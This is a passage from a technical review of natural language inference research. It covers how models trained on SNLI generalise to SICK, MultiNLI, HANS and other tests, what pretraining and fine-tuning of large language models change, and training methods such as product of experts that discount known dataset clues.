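| Strict logic | 29.4% | 57.2% | 88.3% | 92.0% |

Only about a tenth of the training labels had changed, a few hundred pairs in all. That was enough for RoBERTa to learn much of the new standard without losing accuracy elsewhere, but BERT learned little of it. So a small number of examples can change how a strong enough model applies the labels. The changed pairs may also be inherently hard, as Kalouli and colleagues believe, because RoBERTa still got more than 40% of them wrong.

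The new labels did not help in the opposite direction, when models were trained on SICK and tested on SNLI. RoBERTa scored 52.2% with the original labels and 52.3% or 53.0% with the new ones, while BERT got slightly worse. If SICK's missing contradictions had been the main obstacle, restoring about 700 of them across the corpus should have made more difference. Kalouli and colleagues suggest that the models had not learned to handle captions without a verb, such as "boy in field", because SICK contains none. RoBERTa did improve on MultiNLI's matched genres, from 51.4% to 57.3% with the common-sense labels. These results would also fit a difference in labelling conventions, since many unrelated scenes are still labelled neutral in the corrected SICK but not in SNLI.

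### Keeping the sentence vectors and replacing the classifier

Bowman and colleagues' network turns each sentence into a vector, a list of 100 numbers, without using the other sentence. A separate classifier then uses both vectors to choose a label. The researchers knew that this ruled out models that compare the sentences word by word, which might have been more accurate. They chose this design anyway because they wanted to test how well a network can represent the meaning of a sentence, and because such vectors might be useful for other tasks.

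InferSent, the model that Dasgupta and colleagues tested on comparisons, was presented in 2017 as a way to learn "universal" sentence representations from natural language inference data. Anyone who uses its vectors for another task can discard the classifier that learned SNLI's labels and train a new one.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's BiLSTM has the same basic architecture as InferSent. Its 54.5% score on SICK depends on both the vectors and the SNLI classifier, so it is a poor guide to what the vectors contain. The vectors could distinguish a running child from one lying down even if the classifier then assigned the wrong label for SICK. Bowman and colleagues' retrained network supports this possibility, although its vectors changed during the further training.

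### How much of the drop is a failure to generalise

A model fails to generalise when its answer is wrong by the standard it was trained on. By that definition, BERT's answer about the running child is not a failure, and part of its 33.5-point drop from SNLI to SICK should not count as one either.

The students' relabelling gives a rough limit for that part. If new instructions change 17% of the labels, they can raise a model's score by at most 17 points, and only if the model had already given the new answer in every changed case. That would put BERT's accuracy on SICK at about 74%, 16 points below its score on SNLI. On this estimate, different labels explain at most half of the drop. The sample of 224 pairs leaves a margin of error of about five points. The limit could also be too low, because the students had to label unrelated scenes "neutral", while SNLI's workers often called them contradictions.

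The errors that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list also suggest that differences in labelling are only part of the problem. They show ten randomly chosen mistakes that SNLI-trained models made on SICK, five by BERT and five by HBMP. Only three are neutral pairs that the model called contradictions, the error that the same-photo assumption would produce. The others include two pairs that BERT called neutral. In one, "There is no one typing" is followed by "Someone is typing on a keyboard". In the other, a woman takes off a large cloak in one sentence and puts it on in the other. Both pairs would be contradictions under SNLI's own instructions, so BERT was wrong by either dataset's standard. Ten examples are too few to estimate what percentage of the errors are like this.

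Differences in labelling explain much less of the drop on MultiNLI, because its workers followed nearly the same instructions as SNLI's and agreed with one another about as often. BERT scores 8.5 points lower on MultiNLI when it is trained on SNLI instead of MultiNLI. Most of that drop is therefore a real failure to generalise, even though the drop on SICK is more than twice as large.

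## What pretraining and large language models change

When trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, BERT loses about half as many accuracy points as ESIM. The two models differ in architecture, and BERT is also pretrained on general text before it is trained on labelled pairs. Large language models are pretrained on far more text and have many more weights.

### What general text can supply

SNLI has very few sentences about obligations, beliefs or past events, so a network trained on it from scratch has to learn what "should" implies from a few thousand pairs at most. BERT is first pretrained to predict hidden words in 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, where words like "should" are common. In "She should have left at noon, but she ___", "stayed" is more likely than "left", and a model that predicts this reliably must represent part of what "should have" implies. Fine-tuning then only has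 to connect such representations to SNLI's three labels.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) measured the benefit of pretraining by training the same network with and without it. They fine-tuned each model on MultiNLI and tested it on MultiNLI's matched genres and on HANS, where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS |
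|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random starting weights | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Without pretraining, BERT scores 10 points below ESIM on MultiNLI, so its architecture does not explain its advantage over ESIM. Pretraining adds 17 points on MultiNLI and raises its HANS score above chance.

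### Learning from rare exceptions

The general text might have taught BERT enough grammar to handle HANS's sentences whatever MultiNLI contained. Alternatively, it might help BERT learn more from the few MultiNLI pairs that break the overlap rule. Tu and colleagues found evidence that the exceptions are essential. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MultiNLI's training data whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise, about one pair in 540. (McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably because the two groups matched words differently.)

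They then removed the non-entailment pairs with the most word overlap, about 25,000 pairs or 6.4% of the training data, and retrained the models. Most of the pretrained models now scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause such a drop. The pretraining was identical in both cases, so pretraining alone was not enough to do well on HANS.

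The removal also made the overlap rule almost perfectly reliable in the remaining data, so training favoured the rule more strongly. Most of the 25,000 pairs had only partial overlap, so the experiment does not show that the 727 clearest exceptions caused the whole effect.

The pattern of gains on HANS supports the same explanation. About 85% of the 727 exceptions concern the broad word-overlap rule, not the narrower subsequence and constituent rules. BERT-base scored 75.8% on the word-overlap part of HANS, but 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. The SNLI-trained RoBERTa that Le Bras and colleagues tested also did far better on exceptions to the word-overlap rule than on exceptions to the other two.

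Exceptions take longer to learn than ordinary pairs. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers normally stop training when the in-domain score levels off, which is too early for the model to learn the exceptions well. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that extra training on exceptions, identified as pairs that simpler models had difficulty learning, improved a fine-tuned BERT's HANS score but slightly lowered its MultiNLI score.

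Pretraining does not help with every kind of exception. Tu and colleagues also trained models to recognise paraphrases, using 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and tested the models on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. One such pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. BERT scored 36.1% with pretraining and 40.6% without, both worse than chance. The Quora data contains 247 exceptions of this kind, but PAWS sentences are more than twice as long as those in HANS and grammatically more complex. When they trained models directly on nearly 12,000 examples of each test, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS.

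Training BERT on MultiNLI together with SNLI, the Quora pairs and PAWS raised its HANS score from 62.5% to 68.2%, but SNLI contributed little to this gain. Leaving it out of the mixture lowered the score by only 1.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the Quora pairs, although SNLI was the largest dataset.

### Fine-tuning large language models on SNLI

Large language models start with much more relevant knowledge than BERT, so training them on captions could also make them worse at other kinds of inference. In 2025, Stacey and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini (the July 2024 version) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They first prompted each model with three worked examples that included written reasoning. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 SNLI pairs, after which it answered with only a label. The scores after fine-tuning are averages of five runs.

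The outside tests include SciTail, which comes from school science questions, and COPA-NLI, where the task is to choose which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of the premise. They also include INLI, which contains implied entailments that the researchers scored separately from its other pairs, and WANLI, which builds on difficult MultiNLI pairs.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Gemini, prompted | Gemini, fine-tuned |
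|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.0% | 92.5% | 82.4% | 92.6% |
| **Hard outside tests, average** | **64.8%** | **59.6%** | **76.9%** | **65.9%** |
| ANLI round 1 | 77.0% | 66.0% | 79.7% | 72.7% |
| ANLI round 2 | 63.9% | 58.1% | 71.5% | 64.1% |
| ANLI round 3 | 58.3% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 61.5% |
| COPA-NLI | 63.6% | 56.2% | 92.3% | 75.8% |
| INLI, implied entailments | 60.8% | 61.4% | 85.1% | 58.8% |
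| WANLI | 64.9% | 60.6% | 65.4% | 62.6% |
| **Easier outside tests, average** | **83.0%** | **79.6%** | **79.2%** | **81.4%** |
| MultiNLI, matched | 84.6% | 86.9% | 83.2% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 85.1% | 87.2% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| FEVER | 73.5% | 71.2% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| SciTail | 84.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| INLI, other pairs | 87.3% | 80.2% | 84.6% | 85.1% |

Both models improved on MultiNLI after fine-tuning, but accuracy fell on most of the tests from other sources. MultiNLI's workers followed nearly the same instructions as SNLI's, and fine-tuning probably taught the models how these workers separate the three labels. Before fine-tuning, both models scored lower on SNLI than BERT does after training, which would be surprising if understanding the sentences were the only difficulty.

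Dividing the tests into hard and easier ones exaggerates the contrast for GPT-4o-mini. Stacey and colleagues called a test hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, so a large fall in its score could put a test in that group. The first round of ANLI, for example, counts as hard even though GPT-4o-mini scored 77.0% on it when prompted. The average over all eleven outside tests avoids this problem, and it still falls by about 4 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5 for Gemini.

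The SNLI pairs may not have caused the whole fall, because fine-tuning also removed the written reasoning. Reasoning step by step should help with COPA-NLI, which requires comparing two possible causes. Results with different amounts of training data suggest that both changes mattered. GPT-4o-mini averaged 59.7% on the hard tests after fine-tuning on 5,000 SNLI pairs and 59.6% after either 10,000 or 20,000. Because this average barely changed with more SNLI data, the fall could come largely from the change in how the model answers. On SciTail, however, accuracy kept falling, from 76.5% to 72.6% and then 69.7%, which points to the SNLI pairs themselves. Testing a prompted model without written reasoning would have separated the two effects, but the researchers do not report such a test.

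Training data other than captions can have this effect too. Stacey and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs, and it averaged 56.8% on the hard tests, slightly less than after training on SNLI. But it transferred between the two datasets much better than BERT did. On SNLI's test set, the MultiNLI-trained version scored 91.4%, 1.1 points below the SNLI-trained one. On MultiNLI, the SNLI-trained version scored 3.8 points below the MultiNLI-trained one. For BERT, the corresponding gaps were 10.0 and 8.5 points.

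### Comparison with an encoder trained on all of SNLI

DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of SNLI, scored less than one point higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on both SNLI and MultiNLI's matched genres. On the easier outside tests, the two models averaged 79.5% and 79.6%.

The models perform about equally well on SNLI and MultiNLI, but their scores differ clearly on the hard tests. DeBERTa-large averaged 48.4% there, 11 points below the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and 17 below the fine-tuned Gemini. On COPA-NLI, where guessing gets 50%, it scored 51.4%.

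Stacey and colleagues argue that encoders such as DeBERTa are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness. They acknowledge that the newer language models are larger and had much more pretraining, so the comparison does not show that their design explains the difference. Remedies developed for BERT may still work on the newer models, but researchers need to test them again.

### Worked examples or further training

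Studies that compare fine-tuning with prompting disagree about which generalises better. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to unequal comparisons. Some studies gave one method a larger model or more examples, and others fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

To compare fine-tuning and prompting fairly, one study used artificial languages, each a set of symbol strings that an invented grammar can produce. It gave 18 open models the same strings, either as training data or in the prompt. A model passed if it assigned higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones, including strings with only small errors. Fine-tuning worked better on new strings from the same grammar. On strings from other grammars, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only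 when the new grammar was close to the original.

On MultiNLI, by contrast, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalised better than prompting, in line with an earlier study that gave each method 16 examples. This need not conflict with the falls that Stacey and colleagues measured. A model can learn what the task is from 16 examples without changing much else, but from 10,000 captions it can also learn habits specific to captions. The prompted models in the 2025 experiment also had the advantage of written reasoning.

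Prompting does not make small language models competitive with an encoder trained on SNLI. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) reports results for five open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, released between 2023 and 2025, using prompts with zero to 15 examples. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy on MultiNLI ranged from 50.4% for Llama 3.2 3B to 80.9% for Gemma 2 9B. RoBERTa-large, an older encoder that learned the task only from SNLI's captions, scores 85.8%.

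The choice of examples in the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. With five or fewer examples, Phi-4-mini gave nearly every MultiNLI pair the same label, but with 15 it reached 80.7%. Several models did best with a single example if its label was entailment. A low score for a prompted model may reflect the prompt more than the model's ability to draw inferences.

### Whether one outside test predicts another

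Many studies use a single outside test, so it matters whether success on one carries over to others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT from 2022 and OLMo 2 from 2024, on 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI. They used two labels throughout, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows results for the largest model in each family after training on SNLI.

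| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT appears to generalise well when the outside test is MultiNLI, but appears to do no better than chance when it is PAWS. The ranking of OPT and OLMo 2 also depends on the test, with OPT ahead by 16 points on SciTail and behind by 20 on PAWS.

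Simply correlating the scores on two outside tests would be misleading. As fine-tuning makes a model better at SNLI, its scores on both tests may rise for that reason alone. Boglioni and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities vary together once the influence of a third has been removed. They saved each model at many points during fine-tuning. For every outside test *d*, they fitted a curve *f*ᵈ that predicts the score on *d* from the in-domain score. The residual at point *t* is the difference between the actual and the predicted score:

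*e*ₜᵈ = *s*ₜᵈ − *f*ᵈ(*s*ₜ),

where *s*ₜᵈ is the score on test *d* and *s*ₜ is the in-domain score. The partial correlation between two tests is the ordinary correlation between their residuals.

Suppose a model with 90% accuracy on SNLI usually scores 75% on MultiNLI and 60% on HANS, but one checkpoint scores 78% and 57%. Its residuals are +3 and −3 percentage points. If most checkpoints in the training run have residuals with opposite signs like these, the partial correlation between MultiNLI and HANS scores is negative, and choosing the checkpoint with the best MultiNLI score would tend to lower the HANS score.

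Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The same two tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not have stronger correlations. A good result on HANS is therefore weak evidence that a method will help on ANLI or PAWS. But the analysis compares versions of each model saved during fine-tuning, not different finished models. Some of the differences between these versions may be noise, especially for OPT, whose out-of-domain scores rose and fell unpredictably during training. Noise would produce inconsistent correlations even if the tests required the same skills.

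### Changing words without changing the inference

Outside tests usually change several things at once. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) tries to change as little as possible, by replacing a noun, verb or adjective that occurs in both sentences of an SNLI or MultiNLI pair. For example, changing "man" to "woman" in both the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis "A man is playing an instrument" leaves the entailment intact. The overlap between the sentences and most of the clues in the hypothesis also remain, so a model can still use its shortcuts. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 57% on the altered SNLI pairs, where guessing gets 33%.

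The replacements came from language models that predict hidden words. Each had to be more probable in its context than the original word, belong to the same word class and not already occur in the sentence. In a final check of 100 altered pairs per dataset, the inference was intact in every pair, although some SNLI sentences were not fully natural.

The models were about as accurate on the altered pairs as on the originals. Zgreabăn and colleagues then applied a stricter measure, which counts an original pair as correct only if the model correctly labels at least a given share of its altered versions. They found the share at which this stricter score equals the model's ordinary accuracy on the originals. That share would be 100% for a perfectly consistent model. It was about 50% for most models, 54% for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiNLI's mismatched genres, and 58% at best. The researchers conclude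 that the models generalise poorly even to minimal changes.

That conclusion is stronger than the 50% figure justifies. If *X* is the share of a pair's altered versions that a model gets right, then the stricter score at threshold *c* is *P*(*X* ≥ *c*), and its average over all thresholds is

∫₀¹ *P*(*X* ≥ *c*) d*c* = *E*[*X*],

which is the ordinary accuracy on the altered versions, counting each original equally. This was close to the accuracy on the originals. Because the stricter score can only fall as the threshold rises, it must start above its average and end below it, so it will often cross the accuracy on the originals somewhere in the middle.

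Even if a model almost never changes its answer, its stricter score can cross its ordinary accuracy at a threshold of 50%. If a model gets every altered version right for 89% of the originals, none for 10%, and exactly half for the remaining 1%, its ordinary accuracy is 89.5%. Its stricter score is 90% for thresholds up to 50% and 89% above that.

The stricter score's steep fall at high thresholds is better evidence of inconsistency. At thresholds of 60% and above, the score was below ordinary accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and it dropped especially steeply for the two prompted language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. However, the inconsistency was small for most pairs. When models labelled an original pair correctly, they also labelled 97% of its altered versions correctly.

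### Test pairs in the pretraining data

SNLI and its labels have been publicly available since 2015, so web text collected for pretraining may contain them. If it does, a model could reproduce memorised answers, so a high score would not be evidence of inference. Developers often do not disclose their training data. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their language models may have had access to some of the tests from outside SNLI.

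Boglioni and colleagues used two published methods to check OPT and OLMo 2 for memorised text. Most of the results were inconclusive, though they suggested that the models had not memorised the outside tests outright. OLMo 2's training data is public, but it was still hard to check because searching so much text requires an enormous index.

The scores provide some indirect evidence against memorisation. If GPT-4o-mini and Gemini had memorised SNLI's labels and could retrieve them when prompted, they should have scored well above 85.0% and 82.4%. The results on MERGE's altered pairs also suggest that models did not rely on memorised pairs, because ordinary accuracy hardly fell when a word was changed, and a model that relied on them should have done noticeably worse. Neither result rules out subtler effects. A model that has processed thousands of labelled pairs may have learned how annotators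 distinguish neutral from contradiction, even if it cannot recall any of the pairs.

Pretraining also blurs the meaning of "out-of-domain". MultiNLI includes government reports, which are unfamiliar to an ESIM trained on captions, but a language model pretrained on much of the web has probably been trained on similar text. MultiNLI is then out-of-domain only relative to the fine-tuning data. A smaller drop on MultiNLI may therefore mean that fewer kinds of text are new to the model, not that it handles new kinds better.

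### What a drop means for newer models

Even a newer model can have weaknesses that don't show up in its accuracy on captions. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from 2026, on the training pairs of NLI datasets including SNLI and ANLI. Their classifier received only lists of simple facts extracted from the sentences, along with related facts from a database of everyday knowledge. It scored 89.7% on SNLI, only 1.9 points below a version of the same model that received the sentences. On ANLI it scored 48.0% on round 2 and 44.9% on round 3, and the gap between the two versions was 9 to 14 points.

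Boufouss and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the lists of facts, which can omit dates, comparisons and other details that ANLI depends on but captions rarely contain. Adding about 600,000 pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER to the training data raised the ANLI score by only 0.6 points, so a shortage of training pairs is unlikely to explain the gap.

In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) uses drops on outside tests to argue more broadly that language models depend mainly on sophisticated pattern recognition, not deeper reasoning. For natural language inference, Lappin cites the BERT results of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis and a 2024 study of sentence pairs from computer science journals. In that study, the best fine-tuned encoder scored 77.2 on F1, a measure similar to accuracy, and the better of two prompted language models, Llama 2, scored 51.8. Human experts scored an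 estimated 89.3 and non-experts 79.8.

These results support the conclusion for BERT and perhaps for Llama 2, but they provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Few published scores could settle the question, because developers now mostly report broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, as Dikaios and colleagues point out.

A low score after fine-tuning is also more ambiguous for a large language model than for ESIM, which had learned about inference only from its labelled pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 92.3% of the COPA-NLI questions correctly when prompted, but 75.8% after training on SNLI. The model could already compare likely causes, so the lower score shows that training on 10,000 captions, together with the loss of written reasoning, made it worse at using that ability.

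## Training methods that discount known clues

Removing every clue from a finished corpus is impractical, so several groups changed the training procedure instead. Their methods keep SNLI's pairs and labels but reduce what a model learns from pairs whose labels are easy to guess from known clues. In 2019, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang) both adapted an older technique, the product of experts, for this purpose.

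### How a product of experts works

Researchers first train a clue model, which receives too little information to do the task properly. For SNLI this is usually a hypothesis-only model. They then fix its weights and train a main model on both sentences. For each training pair, they multiply the two models' probabilities label by label and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

*p̂*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) · *b*(*y*) / Σ *p*(*k*) · *b*(*k*), summed over the three labels *k*.

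Here *p* is the main model's probability and *b* is the clue model's. The researchers calculate the training error from *p̂* but adjust only the main model's weights. At test time they use *p* alone.

Suppose the clue model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, and the main model gives each label one third. The products are 0.300, 0.017 and 0.017, which rescale to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With the usual error measure, −log *p̂*, where *p̂* is the probability of the correct label, the gradient on that label's score has size 1 − *p̂*. This is 0.67 in ordinary training but 0.10 when training on the rescaled product, so the main model learns little from this pair. If the clue model instead gives the correct label only 0.05, the gradient rises to 0.95.

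The same arithmetic shows why the main model does not have to learn the clue. About 84% of SNLI hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions, and a clue model can give contradiction a probability of 0.84 for them. If the main model gives the three labels equal probability, 84 of every 100 such pairs push its score for contradiction up by 0.16 each, and the other 16 push it down by 0.84 each. These pushes cancel, at about 13.4 in each direction, so training no longer pushes the main model to respond to the word.

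### What the clue model takes away

He and colleagues trained three models on SNLI with different clue models. The table shows accuracy on SNLI's own test set.

| Clue model | Its own accuracy | BERT | ESIM | DAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 90.8% | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Hypothesis only | 61.8% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 83.9% |
| Hand-made features, such as word overlap and negation | 76.7% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
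| Sums of word vectors from both sentences | 81.2% | 84.7% | 62.3% | 62.6% |

A more accurate clue model leaves the main model less to learn from. Word vectors from both sentences contain clues, but they also contain legitimate evidence, such as "dog" in one sentence and "animal" in the other. DAM ignores word order, so it has little left to learn once training discounts the words themselves.

Discounting known clues wastes less data than deleting the pairs that contain them. When He and colleagues removed every pair that the hypothesis-only model labelled correctly, BERT's accuracy fell to 71.2%. Liu and colleagues deleted SNLI training pairs containing phrases that strongly predict a label. Deleting about a third of the corpus raised ESIM's accuracy from 68.2% to 70.9% on test pairs whose clues are all associated with a wrong label. A stricter rule that left 4% of the corpus lowered accuracy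 on those test pairs to 53.8%.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their method also effectively shrinks the training data, because the main model has less need to solve pairs that the clue model already solves. They write that a model would ideally still have to solve those pairs, but without relying on the clues. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, found that clue models poorly predict how the main model handles a pair. The main model can label a pair correctly for a better reason even when the hypothesis contains an obvious clue, and discounting such a pair loses useful training.

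### Learned mixing and reweighting

Multiplying the probabilities is justified if, for any given label, the clues are statistically independent of everything else in the pair. Clark and colleagues tested a case where they are not by adding two tokens to each MultiNLI hypothesis. The first usually revealed the label, and the second showed whether the first was reliable. When the first token was unreliable, the main model gave the label it indicated a probability of only 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give 33%. The main model had learned to offset the clue model's mistakes during training, so it rated that label too low when used alone.

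Their remedy, learned mixing, lets the main model decide how much to trust the clue model on each pair:

*p̂* ∝ *p* · *b*^*g*(*x*),

where *g*(*x*) is a non-negative number that the model learns to calculate from the pair *x*. In the same experiment, this raised accuracy on data with random tokens from 71.9% to 75.8%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training. But a model can also set *g* near zero and absorb the clues itself, as some of theirs did. Clark and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty, whose strength they chose using the test sets because they had no other suitable data.

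Reweighting, a simpler method, multiplies each pair's training error by 1 − *b*(*y*), where *y* is the correct label. The table compares the gradients when the main model assigns equal probability to every label.

| Clue model's probability for the correct label | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

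Reweighting fails when a clue only rules out one label. The clue model then gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on nearly every pair, so all the weights are similar. With a planted clue of this kind, reweighting scored 70.4% and the product method scored 77.3%.

On HANS, however, reweighting worked best for BERT, raising its accuracy from 62.4% to 69.2%, while the product reached 67.9%. The clue model used features such as whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, which is the rule HANS tests. These gains show that training can discount a shortcut researchers have already identified, but they do not show that the resulting model is better in general.

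The HANS results from He and colleagues are harder to interpret. Their BERT model, trained on MultiNLI, had an F1 score of 7.8 on exceptions to the word-overlap rule with ordinary training and 79.8 when they used a hypothesis-only clue model, which cannot detect overlap. But they trained ordinary BERT for four passes through the data and the other version for eight. Longer training and a different random seed can each change BERT's HANS score, so the clue model may explain only part of the improvement.

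### Removing clues from the sentence vector

Adversarial removal changes how the model represents the hypothesis. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) trains InferSent with a second classifier that predicts the label from the hypothesis vector alone. Training improves this classifier, but reverses the sign of its gradient before passing it to the encoder, which produces the vector. The encoder therefore learns to make the label harder to predict without the premise.

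Training on SNLI with this method improved accuracy on nine of 12 test sets, by 0.2 to 6.5 points, but lowered it by about one point on SNLI. The researchers had chosen the method's settings separately for each test set, using development data from the same source as the test data. On MultiNLI the gains were only 1.4 and 1.7 points, which they attribute to MultiNLI containing clues similar to those in SNLI.

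They also replaced some premises with random ones and reversed the gradient for those pairs. This gave much larger gains on a few datasets, but the scores look suspicious when compared with the share of the most common label in Zhang and colleagues' versions of those datasets.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Random premises | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.6% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
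| Add-one-RTE (an inserted adjective) | 66.2% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| SPR (properties of participants in events) | 52.5% | 65.4% | 65.2% |
| FN+ (paraphrased words) | 50.9% | 57.0% | 56.6% |

All four improved scores are within half a point of the score for giving every pair the same answer. The version chosen for Add-one-RTE scored 34.6% on SNLI, no better than guessing. This is most likely because choosing settings on each target dataset favoured models that had largely stopped distinguishing between pairs.

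### Finding clues without naming them

All these methods need someone to specify where the clues are. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) instead used a weak model that sees both sentences, assuming it would learn mostly shortcuts. The weak model, TinyBERT, had 4 million weights, while the main model, BERT-base, had 110 million. Of 1,000 MultiNLI training pairs that TinyBERT had labelled wrongly with high confidence, 430 had a negation in the hypothesis and another 430 had high word overlap, so TinyBERT had learned two known shortcuts without anyone specifying them.

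They then trained BERT in a product with TinyBERT, using either the product's error alone or a mixture of that error and the ordinary one. The scores are averages of six runs.

| Training of BERT | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MultiNLI, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 77.0% |
| Product | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 76.5% |
| Mixture | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 77.6% |

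The product raised accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS by 30 points but lowered it on the entailment half by 17, so accuracy on the whole set rose by about 6 points. It did not help on the hard pairs, which a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

The weak model also can't be too capable. When it had 41 million weights, BERT, the main model, scored 97% on HANS's non-entailment pairs, but 3% on its entailment pairs and 28% on MultiNLI, which is below chance. A weak model of that size already solved most pairs by legitimate means, so BERT learned mainly from the pairs the weak model got wrong.

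### Results on fourteen outside datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared five methods on a BiLSTM trained on SNLI, using the same 14 outside datasets they had tested ordinary models on.

| Training | SNLI | Average of 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6% | 49.4% |
| Adversarial removal | 78.4% | 50.5% |
| Product of experts | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Learned mixing | 56.4% | 51.1% |
| Learned mixing with penalty | 55.0% | 51.0% |
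| Reweighting | 75.4% | 49.9% |

Every method improved the average score on the 14 outside datasets. The product of experts did best, gaining 3.3 points, but it lost 8.3 on SNLI. Zhang and colleagues tuned all the settings on held-out pairs from the same 14 datasets. Someone with only SNLI could not have done this and might have gained less.

The improved average is also low. Always choosing the most common label in each dataset would score about 52.6%, almost the same as the product of experts. BERT reached 62.2% with ordinary training, so pretraining helped far more than any of these methods.

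### Exchanging one shortcut for another

A model that stops using one clue may not start using the meaning of the sentences. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* by building six tasks with two planted clues each. In one, BERT had to decide whether two sentences differed by a synonym, such as "sickness" and "illness", or by an antonym. One clue was a particular verb that usually appeared with one label, and the other was whether the two sentences began with the same phrase.

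The researchers discounted only the first clue, then measured how often BERT's answers agreed with each clue. A model that ignores a clue agrees with it about 50% of the time. The table shows results on three of the tasks before and after training with a product of experts.

| Task | Agreement with discounted clue | Agreement with other clue | Accuracy on pairs with no clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90% → 50% | 75% → 100% | 68% → 70% |
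| "And" and "or" | 85% → 50% | 64% → 75% | 100% → 94% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 92% → 48% | 73% → 100% | 50% → 51% |

BERT relied more on the other clue in all six tasks, under both the product of experts and reweighting. This fits the theory of gradient starvation, since discounting a strong feature lets the model rely on a weaker one. A third method, confidence regularisation, trains a model to be less certain about pairs with known clues. Under this method, BERT relied more on the other clue in three tasks and less in the other three.

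In a further experiment, Ravichander and colleagues planted only one clue, so the model had no other planted shortcut to switch to. The product of experts raised accuracy from 87% to 95% on the easy task of comparing two numbers. On the pronoun task, where guessing gets 50%, accuracy rose only from 50% to 53%. Discounting the clue helped only when BERT could learn the task from the remaining evidence.

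Unlike these tasks, SNLI has many weak clues, and a hypothesis-only model captures many of them at once. A main model trained against it would be more likely to switch to shortcuts that involve both sentences, such as word overlap. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) also concludes that methods that need to know the biases in advance cannot handle several at once, and that results depend heavily on the data used for tuning.

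### A small effect on SNLI in 2026

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) applied a related method to ELECTRA-small, an encoder model with 14 million weights. The model's accuracy on SNLI barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while its agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%.

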